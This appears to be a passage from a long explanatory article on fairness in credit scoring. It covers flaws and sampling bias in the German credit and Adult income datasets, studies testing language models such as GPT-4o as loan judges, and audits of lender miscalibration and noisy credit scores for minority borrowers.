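Kamiran and Calders instead change some of the training labels until the two groups have the same share of good ones, a method they call "massaging". They use a ranking model to pick the borderline cases. In the full German file, this would mean relabelling 23 young defaulters as repayers and 23 older repayers as defaulters, after which 70% of each group would have a good label. *Classifying without discriminating* reports that massaging greatly reduced the disparity in predictions without losing too much accuracy. Relabelling is easier to defend when the labels are biased decisions than it is here, where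 it falsifies a record of who repaid.

Deleting the sensitive trait narrows the gap between groups only slightly. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011), a decision tree trained on the German data gave good ratings to members of the favoured group more often, by 11.1 percentage points. Without the sensitive trait, presumably age, the gap was still 9.3 points, because other facts in the file are correlated with that trait.

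*Fair Forests* reports an even better tradeoff between fairness and accuracy. It changes how a decision tree chooses its splits so that the tree avoids attributes correlated with age, and this slightly improved accuracy on the German data. The fair version of logistic regression was less accurate than the ordinary one.

On this data, a method can score well on accuracy and fairness without being useful to a lender. A lender that approved everyone would be right 70% of the time, compared with 68.9% for an ordinary decision tree in the same study. Approving everyone would also score zero, as the fair forest did, on both the difference between age groups and the difference between similar applicants. By Hofmann's rule, however, it would cost more than twice as much as refusing everyone.

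### Errors in the file

For 25 years, most researchers used a faulty description of the data. The statistician Ulrike Grömping traced the file to older German sources and published corrections in 2019. The documentation for the corrected version, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), reports severe errors in the old version's coding.

Grömping found that the column for foreign workers was reversed, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers appear to be German in the old version. The column that combines sex and marital status uses the same code for single men and for women who are not single, so nobody can tell a borrower's sex from it. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) found that many researchers kept extracting sex from that column and testing for gender bias years after the correction. The loan amounts were also transformed in a way that kept their order, and the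 original values are lost.

Age is recorded as a number of years, so these mistakes do not affect the comparison between young and older borrowers, but the sampling does. The file contains a far higher share of bad loans than the bank really had because whoever compiled it deliberately oversampled them. If 5% of the bank's loans actually went bad (an invented figure), the file makes the odds of default about eight times too high for everyone. The real default rate would then be about 8% for young borrowers and 4% for older ones, a difference of 4 points instead of 15.

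Oversampling also makes Hofmann's threshold too low for scores from this file. A model trained on the file would give a score of one in six to an applicant whose real chance of default was about 2.4%, so a lender that applied the rule to the raw score would refuse many people it should approve. On the scale of the file, the right threshold would be about 62%. At that level, by the same bell-curve estimate, the lender would wrongly refuse about 8% of young repayers and 3% of older ones, compared with 86% and 49% in the first table. The very high refusal rate for young repayers therefore depends on treating the file as representative of the bank's customers. If the compilers chose the bad loans at random, the AUCs are more reliable, because they do not depend on how common default is.

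### The people the bank refused

The file contains only loans that the bank granted. Nobody knows how many people the bank refused between 1973 and 1975, how old they were, or whether they would have repaid, so even a perfect record of the granted loans could not show whether it treated young applicants fairly.

In an invented example, 1,000 young applicants and 1,000 older ones have the same risks. In each group, 500 people have a 5% chance of default, 300 have a 15% chance and 200 have a 40% chance. The bank lends to all the older applicants except the riskiest 200, and 8.75% of its older borrowers default. If it lends only to the safest 500 young applicants, 5% of its young borrowers default. If it lends to all 1,000, 15% do. Young borrowers would therefore look safer than older ones in the bank's records if it discriminated against them, and riskier if it favoured them. The higher default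 rate of young borrowers in the German data could reflect lenient treatment, equal treatment of a riskier group, or stricter treatment of a much riskier one.

Missing applicants can also undermine attempts to make a score fairer. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018), an earlier paper by Kallus and Zhou, examined credit card data in which only accepted applicants had a repayment record. They split the applicants at the median age, about 32, and imagined that the lender had screened people by income. Young people tend to earn less, so the young people who passed were an unusually strong subset of their group. Thresholds that treated both age groups equally among accepted applicants could then leave the younger group worse off among all applicants. When the imagined lender screened by income per dependant, the older group was worse off instead, because older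 people tend to have larger households. An analyst who sees only the accepted applicants cannot tell which group is worse off.

A lender could fill the gap by approving some applicants it would normally refuse and recording whether they repay, but nobody can do that for 1975. The file is also old. It describes borrowers in West Germany who paid in marks, and one of its 20 facts about each borrower is whether they had a telephone landline. Results from it can show how a method behaves on a small dataset, but not whether today's lenders wrongly refuse young people. *Representation Fidelity* uses the file to test whether a lender's data match what applicants write about themselves, and considers the age of the data and the oversampling less of a problem for that purpose than for credit scoring.

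### Language models as credit judges

Some researchers now use the file to test whether language models can judge loan applications. Lavecchia, Fadanelli and colleagues, all from the credit information company CRIF, gave GPT-4o descriptions of 300 borrowers and asked whether each was a low or high risk (*Comparing Credit Risk Estimates in the Gen-AI Era*, 2025). The prompt included 50 or 250 other borrowers as examples, with their outcomes. The researchers used the probability the model assigned to its answer as a risk score and compared eight versions of the prompt with a logistic regression.

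The logistic regression had an AUC of 0.80, while GPT-4o's was between 0.67 and 0.74. In half of the versions, the examples given to GPT-4o were the past borrowers most similar to the applicant. Averaging those borrowers' outcomes gave an AUC of 0.78 to 0.80, which was higher than GPT-4o's.

Lavecchia and colleagues sorted the borrowers into six age bands and found the largest difference in either error rate between any two bands. It was 23 percentage points for the logistic regression and between 21 and 47 points for GPT-4o, whose gap was larger in seven of the eight versions. This measure is noisy because the test set had about 90 defaulters, or 15 per band on average, and the largest of many differences tends to be inflated by chance.

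Lavecchia and colleagues nonetheless conclude that GPT-4o was slightly fairer overall, on a measure that combines age, gender and foreign-worker status. This measure is weak support for their conclusion, because the dataset does not identify gender and puts more than 95% of borrowers in one foreign-worker category.

The faults in the file matter more for a language model than for a regression. A regression learns from the data how each category relates to default, so swapping two categories' names changes nothing. A language model's predictions may also depend on information about those names from its training. The sample prompts present loans from the 1970s in dollars, and they describe the same two men as foreign workers in one format and domestic workers in the other. GPT-4o may therefore have assessed some applicants using false information.

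Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *Accept or Deny?*, tested ten open language models on loans from Germany, Ghana and the United States. When they supplied each applicant's details in a standard data format, none of the models beat a logistic regression, and many approved or refused nearly everyone. Rewriting the details as sentences changed both accuracy and the gaps between groups, with no consistent pattern. The wording of the prompt mattered much more on the German loans than on the others. They also tested for gender bias, and on the German loans one model fine-tuned for finance had a 16-point gap between men and women who would repay. The German file mixes single men with married women, so it is unclear what that gap measures.

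Both teams used models from 2024 or earlier, so their results do not show how well current models would do. A better score from a newer model would also be hard to interpret, because the German data have been public since 1994 and the model may have been trained on the 1,000 outcomes.

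## The Adult income data: race and the $50,000 line

Researchers often use the Adult income data to test lending models, although it contains no loans. The German file, by contrast, records what happened to real loans. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) describes 48,842 Americans by 14 facts, including age, education, occupation, marital status, race, sex and weekly hours. The task is to predict whether each person's income was above $50,000 a year. The file covers people over 16 who worked and had an adjusted gross income above $100.

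The repository lists the source of the Adult data only as the "1994 Census database". Ding and colleagues traced the data to the 1994 Current Population Survey, for which the Census Bureau interviews about 60,000 households a month. They rebuilt the file by searching more than 400 survey variables for exact matches to its columns. Their version has 49,531 people and gives each person's income in dollars instead of a yes/no label. By 2021 they had counted more than 300 algorithmic fairness papers that used Adult.

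Many of these papers use the income label to stand in for another outcome. In Fairlearn's *GridSearch with Census Data*, a worked example for a fairness software toolkit, the developers "pretend" that the label records whether each person repaid a loan. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses the same label as a decision to advance a job applicant. Income affects whether people can repay, but the file has no debts or payment history, and some high earners default.

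If the label stands in for repayment, the bad outcome is an income of $50,000 or less. A false positive is then a high earner whom the model classifies as a low earner, so a lender would wrongly refuse them a loan.

### More accurate for Black people, but worse for Black high earners

Kallus and Zhou trained a logistic regression on 30,162 of these records and averaged the results over 50 random splits, as they did with the Broward and German data. The table gives the chance that the model ranked the high earner above the low earner.

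| Pair compared | Ranked correctly | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Black high earner, Black low earner | 0.923 | 0.007 |
| White high earner, white low earner | 0.898 | 0.004 |
| Black high earner, white low earner | 0.865 | 0.010 |
| White high earner, Black low earner | 0.944 | 0.004 |
| Black high earner, any low earner | 0.874 | 0.009 |
| White high earner, any low earner | 0.905 | 0.003 |
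| Black low earner, any high earner | 0.943 | 0.004 |
| White low earner, any high earner | 0.895 | 0.004 |

The first two rows compare people only with others of their own race, and in these rows the model is more accurate for Black people. Most Black people in the file are low earners with very low scores, so a Black high earner stands out among them. White low earners tend to have higher scores than Black low earners, and Black high earners tend to have lower scores than white high earners. The scores of Black high earners and white low earners therefore overlap more, and the model more often ranks a Black high earner below a white low earner.

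A lender that set interest rates by this ranking would charge the Black high earner more than the white low earner in 13.5% of such pairs, and the white high earner more than the Black low earner in 5.6%. The difference between the groups is larger for low earners (0.943 against 0.895) than for high earners (0.874 against 0.905). Kallus and Zhou conclude that the main effect is to make low-income white people look like high earners, which could get them better loan terms than they should have.

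The group that Kallus and Zhou call Black probably includes everyone who is not white. The value for white high earners against all low earners, 0.905, is a weighted average of 0.898 against white low earners and 0.944 against "Black" low earners. These figures imply that the "Black" group makes up about 15% of low earners. In Adult, Black people are about 11% of low earners, while everyone who is not white makes up about 16%.

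Differences in base rates are enough to explain the whole gap. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* reports that 25.4% of white people and 15.3% of others in Adult earn more than $50,000. With these rates and the two within-group AUCs, the bell-curve method used earlier for Broward predicts cross-group values of 0.868 and 0.943, and Kallus and Zhou measured 0.865 and 0.944. A calibrated score would produce almost exactly the gap they found, and whether that gap is unfair depends on the same disagreement as in Broward.

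Kallus and Zhou's S-shaped adjustment nearly closed the gap, bringing the two cross-group values to 0.895 and 0.898, and lowered the overall AUC only from 0.905 to 0.902. As in Broward, though, the adjusted scores would lose their calibration.

The disadvantage also appears when a model makes a yes/no prediction. Ding and colleagues trained a gradient-boosted model, which combines many small decision trees, on their rebuilt file. It correctly identified 58.0% of white high earners and 46.5% of Black high earners. A lender that approved only the people the model predicted to be high earners would wrongly refuse 42.0% of white high earners and 53.5% of Black ones.

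### Where $50,000 falls

The median US income in 1994 was $26,000, well below the $50,000 threshold in the Adult data. Ding and colleagues place $50,000 at the 76th percentile of incomes overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Accuracy on Adult is higher for Black people and women largely because so few of them earned more than that.

| | At or below $50,000 | Accuracy of a logistic regression | Gain over predicting "low" for everyone |
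|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 76% | 85% | 9 points |
| Black people | 88% | 91.4% | about 3 points |
| Women | 89% | 92.7% | about 4 points |

A model that predicted an income of $50,000 or less for every Black person in the Adult data would be right 88% of the time but would misclassify every Black person who earned more.

Kallus and Zhou's Brier scores need the same caution because they depend on each group's base rate. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The scores are 0.075 for Black people and 0.111 for white people, but predicting each group's base rate for everyone in it would already give about 0.13 and 0.19. The model reduces that error by about 42% for Black people and 41% for white people.

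### Moving the line without moving anyone

The label threshold determines who counts as a high earner, so moving it can change a measured gap even if the model's ranking stays the same. Suppose a model has ranked ten people by predicted income, five from each of two invented groups, E and F.

| Rank | Group | Actual income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | $80,000 |
| 2 | F | $40,000 |
| 3 | E | $45,000 |
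| 4 | E | $30,000 |
| 5 | E | $60,000 |
| 6 | E | $20,000 |
| 7 | F | $30,000 |
| 8 | F | $28,000 |
| 9 | F | $15,000 |
| 10 | E | $10,000 |

A lender approves the top four. The next table compares the groups with the label threshold at $50,000 and at $25,000.

| | Line at $50,000 | Line at $25,000 |
|---|---|---|
| High earner from E ranked above low earner from F | 75% (3 of 4 pairs) | 100% (3 of 3) |
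| High earner from F ranked above low earner from E | 100% (4 of 4 pairs) | 75% (6 of 8) |
| High earners from E refused | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| High earners from F refused | 0 of 1 | 2 of 4 |

At $50,000 the model seems to disadvantage E, because it ranks E's only high earner below someone from F who earns $40,000. At $25,000 it seems to disadvantage F, because two people from F who earn $30,000 or just under now count as high earners, and the model ranks them below someone from E who earns $20,000. The lender's decisions are the same in both cases. Only demographic parity gives the same result at both lines, because it doesn't depend on income and the lender approves two people from each group.

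In practice, developers retrain the model when the label changes, so the ranking changes too. Ding and colleagues retrained the model for a range of income lines, then applied three common methods of reducing the gap between groups: changing the training data, adding a fairness rule during training, and adjusting the finished model's predictions.

Reaching either demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy much more when the income threshold was near $25,000 than when it was near $50,000. This is probably because about half of all people earn more than $25,000, so the methods have to change more predictions. A paper that uses only the standard $50,000 label can therefore underestimate how much accuracy would be lost in a decision that depends on an ordinary income. When the second method enforced demographic parity, the violation of equal opportunity grew steadily as the income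 threshold rose. At the highest thresholds, so few people counted as high earners that the equal opportunity results were too imprecise to compare the methods.

Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) also moved the income line, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, in a study of anonymised data, *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* The gaps between groups peaked when the line was near the middle of the distribution and were smaller below the 30th percentile or above the 70th. Adult's line is at the 76th, where the gaps were smaller. Arcolezi and colleagues advise against splitting at the median because it tends to maximise disparities. This advice is risky if the aim is to find out how a model treats people, because a developer could follow it to report a smaller gap without changing any decision. Their other suggestion, to test several lines, is better.

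Adult defines income as adjusted gross income, a tax measure, while a related file, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census-Income (KDD)* (2000), uses total personal income. The documentation warns that the two labels may behave differently.

### The replacement data

Ding and colleagues built new datasets from the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. The law requires people to answer it. Their software package, folktables, offers five prediction tasks. The table shows the national data for 2018.

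| Outcome to predict | People | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | Accuracy of a gradient-boosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| Public health insurance (low-income people under 65) | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| Same address a year earlier (young adults) | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| In work | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| Commute longer than 20 minutes | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

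Users can set a different income line and choose any state or Puerto Rico, and any year from 2014 to 2018. None of the tasks involves a loan. Ding and colleagues intend the data for testing methods, not as a study of discrimination in any particular field.

The new income task keeps the $50,000 line so that it can replace Adult, but the line now falls at about the 63rd percentile of the people in the data. In the 1994 data, the model identified 58.0% of white high earners and 46.5% of Black ones, a gap of 11.5 percentage points. In the 2018 data, it identified 66.5% and 51.7%, a gap of 14.8 points. Ding and colleagues take this as evidence that larger datasets and the passage of time do not necessarily reduce disparities. But a larger share of people earned more than $50,000 in 2018, and their own experiments show that gaps depend on where the line falls, so some of the increase could come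 from the line's new position.

Their results by state do not have this problem, since the year and the income line are the same. A national model predicted high incomes for white people 17.7 percentage points more often than for Black people. Adjusting its predictions to remove that gap reduced accuracy from 81.7% to 79.2%. When they built and adjusted a separate model for each state, accuracy fell by less than one point in some states and by about five in others. A model that satisfied demographic parity in the state where they trained it often failed to do so elsewhere. The results were steadier over time: a model trained on 2014 data became slightly less accurate by 2018, while the gap hardly changed.

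Researchers now use the new data, and *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) builds its tests on the five tasks, but they still use the old file too. In November 2026, *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* called Adult arguably the most studied benchmark in machine learning. That paper divides the people below $50,000 into two classes by education, which gives the same records yet another label.

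### Language models on Adult

In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Adult to compare language models with ordinary machine learning. They turned each record into a sentence and asked the language models to predict the person's income. The ordinary models were a logistic regression, a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network, all trained on 80% of the file. The table shows the results for race, before any attempt to reduce bias.

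| | Accuracy | Gap in share predicted to be high earners | Gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models, average of four | 84.9% | 9.8 points | 7.7 points |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 76.7% | 21.3 | 16.1 |
| GPT-5, no examples | 83.4% | 16.3 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking, no examples | 82.4% | 14.9 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no examples | 77.7% | 19.3 | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2, no examples | 74.6% | 30.5 | 33.6 |
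| GPT-4o-mini, trained on the file | 87.1% | 9.3 | 5.9 |

Without examples, GPT-5 was almost as accurate as the ordinary models, but its gap in false positive rates was nearly three times as large. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek were about as accurate as predicting a low income for everyone, which would be right about 76% of the time. When results were averaged over eight bias-reduction methods for each approach, the ordinary models were still significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons with the four newer language models.

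These results are good evidence that someone with thousands of labelled records should train a model on them before relying on a language model's unaided judgment. Training GPT-4o-mini on the same records removed most of its disadvantage. The study is weak evidence about how a language model would treat loan applicants, because the label is income, the incomes are from 1994, and only the $50,000 line was tested. A model that applied recent pay levels to these jobs would predict too many high earners, and that error could affect the groups differently. As with the German file, the language models may have seen the data during training, although Li and colleagues note that this would probably help them. All of these language models have since been superseded.

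Li and colleagues also tried to explain why earlier studies had found language models fairer. Those studies used test sets with equal numbers from each combination of group and income label. When Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on 512 people drawn at random from Adult instead of 512 balanced this way, the average racial gap in the share predicted to be high earners rose from 5.7 to 11.5 points. This makes sense because balancing gives both groups the same base rate of high earners.

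The racial gap in false positive rates also grew, from 9.0 to 17.2 points, but balancing is a poor explanation. The rate is calculated only among high earners, so it should not depend on how many of them the test includes. A random sample of 512 people from Adult contains only about 11 high earners who are not white, so one person can move that group's rate by 9 points. The researchers measure the gap without regard to its direction, so chance differences of that size inflate it. The corresponding gap between men and women hardly changed (9.3 points against 8.9). The results in the table are more reliable because those tests used a fifth of the file.

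In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026) tested three small language models on 1,000 Adult records, balanced by race and income, with zero, four or eight examples in the prompt. They found the results so sensitive to how they chose the examples that the test could not isolate the models' own bias.

A language model can also rank people well but be a poor basis for a threshold. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that language models' risk scores often have high AUCs but are badly calibrated, as earlier work had found on US census tasks. Applicants whom such a model scored at a 20% risk of default would not actually default 20% of the time, so a lender would have to check the scores against real repayments before using them to refuse loans. Adult has no repayment data.

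## Real loans: when a score is less accurate for one group

Repayment records can show whether a lender charges borrowers a fair price. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) used them to audit a large US online lender whose software approves and prices unsecured personal loans with no human involved. Their main data cover 79,251 three-year loans from 2019 and include every input to the lender's risk model. They found that Black borrowers paid slightly less than their risk justified, and women slightly more.

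Other research has found that credit scores are less accurate for minority applicants and lead lenders to refuse many who would repay. This can happen even when scores underestimate the group's risk on average, because they can still be wrong about most of its members.

### The profit test

Simple comparisons of the platform's loans give conflicting evidence about bias. Black borrowers paid an average annual percentage rate (APR, the yearly cost of a loan including fees) of 20.2%, compared with 19.4% for white borrowers, which looks like a disadvantage. But 13.4% of Black borrowers defaulted, compared with 10.7% of white borrowers, which could mean that the platform held Black applicants to a looser standard.

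Comparing groups' average prices or default rates is not a reliable test for bias. A riskier group should pay more on average. Default rates can differ between groups that face the same threshold because one group's approved borrowers may be further from it, a problem called inframarginality. Researchers often use a regression to adjust for each borrower's risk factors, but they rarely have all the facts the lender used. If they did, the regression would show no effect of race, because race is not an input to the software.

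Coots and colleagues instead compared profits, a test that the economist Gary Becker proposed. If a lender prices risk correctly, the extra interest from a riskier group makes up for its extra defaults, and every group is about equally profitable. Suppose a lender wants to earn 8% on one-year loans and loses everything when a borrower defaults. If *p* is the chance of default and *r* the interest rate, it needs

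(1 − *p*)(1 + *r*) = 1.08

To earn 8%, a lender has to charge 20% interest to a group with a 10% default rate and about 24% to a group with a 13% default rate. If its model wrongly predicts a 10% default rate for both, it charges everyone 20% and earns only 4.4% from the second group.

For real loans with monthly payments, Coots and colleagues used the internal rate of return, the yearly discount rate at which the repayments are worth what the lender paid out. They added up each group's payments month by month and calculated one return per group.

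| Borrowers | Loans | Defaulted | Average APR | Lender's yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 38,070 | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Hispanic | 14,982 | 12.4% | 20.3% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 4,795 | 10.6% | 19.1% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Black | 8,234 | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| Women | 31,383 | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Men | 34,375 | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |

Black and Hispanic borrowers paid almost the same interest rate, but Black borrowers defaulted more often. Men and women also paid almost the same interest rate, but men defaulted more often.

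The lender earned less on loans to Black borrowers and to men, although it had expected to earn more. It sets a higher target return for loans with a higher expected loss, so it deliberately accepts lower returns from safer borrowers. But its targets for Black borrowers and for men were among the highest, so this policy doesn't explain the lower returns.

Black borrowers and men might also be better at shopping around and accept only the offers that are good value. Coots and colleagues tested this with 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023. They estimated what the platform would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first asked for, and found the same gaps. Black applicants also accepted 16.4% of the platform's offers, against 13.4% for white applicants, which is not what one would expect if they were choosier. (Men did turn down slightly more offers than women.)

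### Risks the model gets wrong

The most likely explanation is miscalibration. The platform did not share its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a model on the same information, excluding race and gender. The model was well calibrated for men and for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, but it clearly underestimated Black borrowers' chance of default and slightly overestimated women's. Among borrowers with the same APR, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and men more often than women, which suggests that the platform's own model has the same fault.

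The cause of the miscalibration is unclear. Coots and colleagues suggest that people with the same recorded finances may differ in unrecorded ways, such as whether relatives can help them in a bad month.

Credit scores have a similar problem on a much larger scale. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a VantageScore of 650, 61% of Black people became delinquent in the next four years, compared with 47% of white people and 39% of Asian people. The score also understated the risk of people from poor families. The error was largest for people in their early to mid-twenties, because differences in missed payments appear before the scores reflect them.

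When Coots and colleagues added race and gender to their model, its scores became calibrated for every group. The AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, so a developer who checked only the AUC would not have noticed the miscalibration or its correction.

Coots and colleagues estimate that the repair would lower approval rates by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and 0.5 points for men. Approval rates would rise by about 1 point for white, Hispanic and Asian applicants and 1.5 points for women. Average APRs would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men, and would hardly change for other groups. On a three-year loan of $7,500, an extra 0.8 points costs about $3 a month. Women's average rate might stay the same because the additional women approved would be riskier and pay more.

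These are only estimates, since US law does not let lenders use race or gender this way. The new prices would match each group's average risk, but the model would be hardly any better at telling which Black borrowers will default. About 87% of the platform's Black borrowers did not default, and many of them would pay more because of the 13% who did.

### What the audit could miss

The profit test checks the prices of loans, not decisions to approve them. A lender could refuse half of its qualified Black applicants at random, charge the rest a fair rate and still pass. The main results come only from people who accepted a loan, so they give little evidence about applicants whom the platform turned away.

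The platform had to infer race from names and addresses, and gender from first names, because lenders aren't allowed to collect this information for personal loans. It could not infer race for 15% of borrowers or gender for 17%. Wrong inferences put some borrowers in the wrong group, so the real gaps may be larger than the measured ones. The company behind VantageScore once used zip codes to infer race and reported that its score had no racial bias. Bakker and colleagues repeated that test and found that using zip codes was the main reason it had shown no bias.

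The audit covers one lender, and most of the repayments on its 2019 loans fell during the pandemic, when government aid and payment pauses may have affected groups differently. The finding about Black borrowers is still fairly convincing, because several other studies of credit scores have found the same error. The size of the error at other lenders is much less certain.

### Thin files and noisy scores

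A score can also be noisy, meaning it is too high for some people and too low for others even if it is right on average. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise*, measured this for mortgage applicants, using credit records for 50 million people from 2009 to 2017. To include rejected applicants, they looked at whether people fell 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, within two years. More than 90% of applicants had at least one other kind of loan.

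The AUC of the VantageScore was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest, largely because these applicants more often have "thin" credit files, with few accounts or a short history. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. They were also about twice as likely to have a serious default on file, which makes later defaults harder to predict. Blattner told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that one default several years ago "may not tell much about the future", yet a single missed payment can disproportionately lower the score of someone with a thin file.

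Blattner and Nelson then tried to narrow the accuracy gap with better models. They trained a logistic regression and two machine-learning models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit file. Neither training a separate model for each group nor giving minority applicants more weight in training narrowed the gap. This suggests that the gap comes from the credit files rather than the models.

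Differences in what credit files contain, such as the amount of credit history and past defaults, explain 46% of the accuracy gap between minority and other applicants. Most of the rest comes from people with no past defaults. Lenders may fail to report some first defaults, or minority borrowers may have less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to predict. Adding records of payday loans, which ordinary credit files leave out, did not help.

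### How noise turns good borrowers away

Blattner and Nelson estimate that the typical random error in the score is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. The following invented example illustrates the effect on approvals. In each of two groups of 1,000 applicants, true creditworthiness follows the same bell curve, with an average of 600 and a standard deviation of 50 on the scale of a credit score. The lender wants to approve everyone whose true creditworthiness exceeds 640, but sees only a score, which equals true creditworthiness plus a random error. The standard deviation of the error is 25 points in the first group and 55 in the second.

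A sensible lender puts less trust in a noisy score, and assumes that an applicant is closer to the average than the score suggests:

estimated quality = 600 + *w* × (score − 600), where *w* = 50² / (50² + error²)

The weight *w* is 0.80 for the first group and 0.45 for the second. An applicant with a score of 680 therefore has an estimated quality of 664 in the first group, which is enough for a loan, and 636 in the second, which is not.

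| | Accurate score | Noisy score |
|---|---|---|
| Truly above 640 | 212 | 212 |
| Score needed for approval | 650 | 688 |
| Approved | 186 | 117 |
| Truly above 640 but refused | 65 (31%) | 135 (64%) |
| Truly below 640 but approved | 39 | 40 |

The lender applies the same standard to both groups and does not need to know anyone's race, because it can see when an applicant has little credit history. It still refuses twice as many good applicants in the second group.

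Noise lowers a group's approval rate only when the group's average applicant falls below the threshold. If the average score is 600 and the lender approves everyone above 560, a noisy score leaves more people close to 600, so the lender approves more of them. In the mortgage data, lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of others, so the average minority applicant probably fell below the threshold and noise probably reduced minority approvals.

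To estimate the effect on real mortgages, Blattner and Nelson modeled a lender that sees a credit score and other information, such as the size of the deposit. If the score were as precise for minority applicants as for others, their approval rate would rise by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap. Nearly half of that increase would come from lenders refusing fewer applicants whose risk is acceptable, whether or not those applicants would default. For low-income applicants, the approval rate would rise by only 0.8 points, partly because lenders would also stop approving some people who are too risky.

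Lenders' other information already helps. In a version of the model where they used only the credit score, the gap in wrongful refusals widened.

Blattner and Nelson also compared the applicants whom lenders only just approved. Banks lend more shortly before regulators check how well they serve poorer neighbourhoods, and the default rate on those extra loans shows how risky borderline applicants are. That rate was 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others. Lenders therefore seem to have held both groups to about the same standard, and the disadvantage to minority applicants came from the information lenders had.

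The estimate of half the gap depends on a model in which risks and errors follow bell curves. The estimate also combines all minorities into one group, infers race from names and addresses, and relies mainly on people refinancing their homes. But the link between thin files and weaker scores does not depend on the model, and it can sustain itself, because people refused a mortgage for having a thin file don't get the loan that would have added to their credit history.

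### Who gains from a better model

Replacing an inaccurate score with a more flexible model may not help all groups equally. *Predictably Unequal* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compares traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on US mortgages. Switching to machine learning was less likely to lower the predicted risk for Black and Hispanic borrowers than for others. In a simulated market where lenders set interest rates with these predictions, the switch widened the gaps in rates both between racial groups and within them.

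A flexible model can have this effect in two ways. It can find patterns that a simpler formula misses, such as a debt level that is safe for one kind of borrower and risky for another. It can also infer a borrower's race from other data and use it in the prediction, which Fuster and colleagues call triangulation. They attribute most of the change to the first. Blattner and Nelson's results fit this, since their machine-learning models predicted minority status better than the logistic regression did, but the gap in accuracy between groups was about the same.

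### Why the studies do not contradict each other

The three studies found different faults, all of which can appear in one invented example. A lender's score gives 200 people the same 10% risk of default. In group G, 85 people have a true risk of 5% and 15 have a true risk of 25%, for an average of 8%. In group H, 65 people have a true risk of 5% and 35 have a true risk of 25%, for an average of 12%. The table shows the risk the lender would assign to each person now and after two possible changes.

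| | Current score | Group added to the model | New facts that tell people apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe people in G (85) | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| Risky people in G (15) | 10% | 8% | 25% |
| Safe people in H (65) | 10% | 12% | 5% |
| Risky people in H (35) | 10% | 12% | 25% |

The current score is miscalibrated in H's favour because it puts the group's average risk at 10% when it is actually 12%. Coots and colleagues found the same pattern for Black borrowers. The lender loses money on H as a group, and people in G pay too much on average, as women did on the fintech platform.

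Yet 65 of the 100 people in H are charged as if their risk were twice what it really is. If the lender refused everyone with an estimated risk above 7%, it would turn all 65 away. Blattner and Nelson describe this harm, which falls on people whose credit files do not show how low their risk is.

Adding the group to the model corrects the averages but hurts the safe people in H. Better information helps them, but it also identifies the risky people, of whom H has more, so 85% of G would gain but only 65% of H. This resembles what Fuster and colleagues found when they introduced machine learning. A regulator who wants to help safe borrowers with thin files should therefore look for better data about them, such as rent payments, rather than expect much from a model that includes race.

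Noise alone can cause miscalibration. When a score is noisy, a person with a high score is likely to have been lucky, and their true quality is probably closer to their group's average than the score suggests. If one group has a lower average, its members will default more often than others with the same score, even if the score has no built-in bias. Blattner and Nelson showed this in simulations. Bakker and colleagues found that among people with the same later repayment record, Black people had started with lower scores. The COMPAS scores in Broward County showed both patterns.

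The studies also differ in that Coots and colleagues looked at people who got a personal loan, while Blattner and Nelson looked at everyone who applied for a mortgage. Applicants the fintech platform refused because of a thin file would not appear in its loan returns. The evidence on mortgage applicants is also mixed. Bakker and colleagues report that a 2024 version of Blattner and Nelson's work found no miscalibration by race in that group.

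### Mortgage refusals in recent data

*The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data* (García and Garriga, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study, covers more than 30 million mortgage applications to buy a home from 2018 to 2024. In 2024, lenders refused 27.2% of Black applicants and 12.1% of white applicants. Among applicants to the same lender with similar incomes and loans, Black applicants were 7.8 percentage points more likely to be refused. When the comparison wasn't limited to the same lender, the gap was 13.9 points, so part of the gap arises because Black applicants more often apply to lenders that refuse more people.

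Interest rates differ much less. The median rate in 2024 was 6.50% for Black borrowers and 6.62% for white borrowers, but from 2018 to 2022 Black borrowers usually paid about an eighth of a percentage point more.

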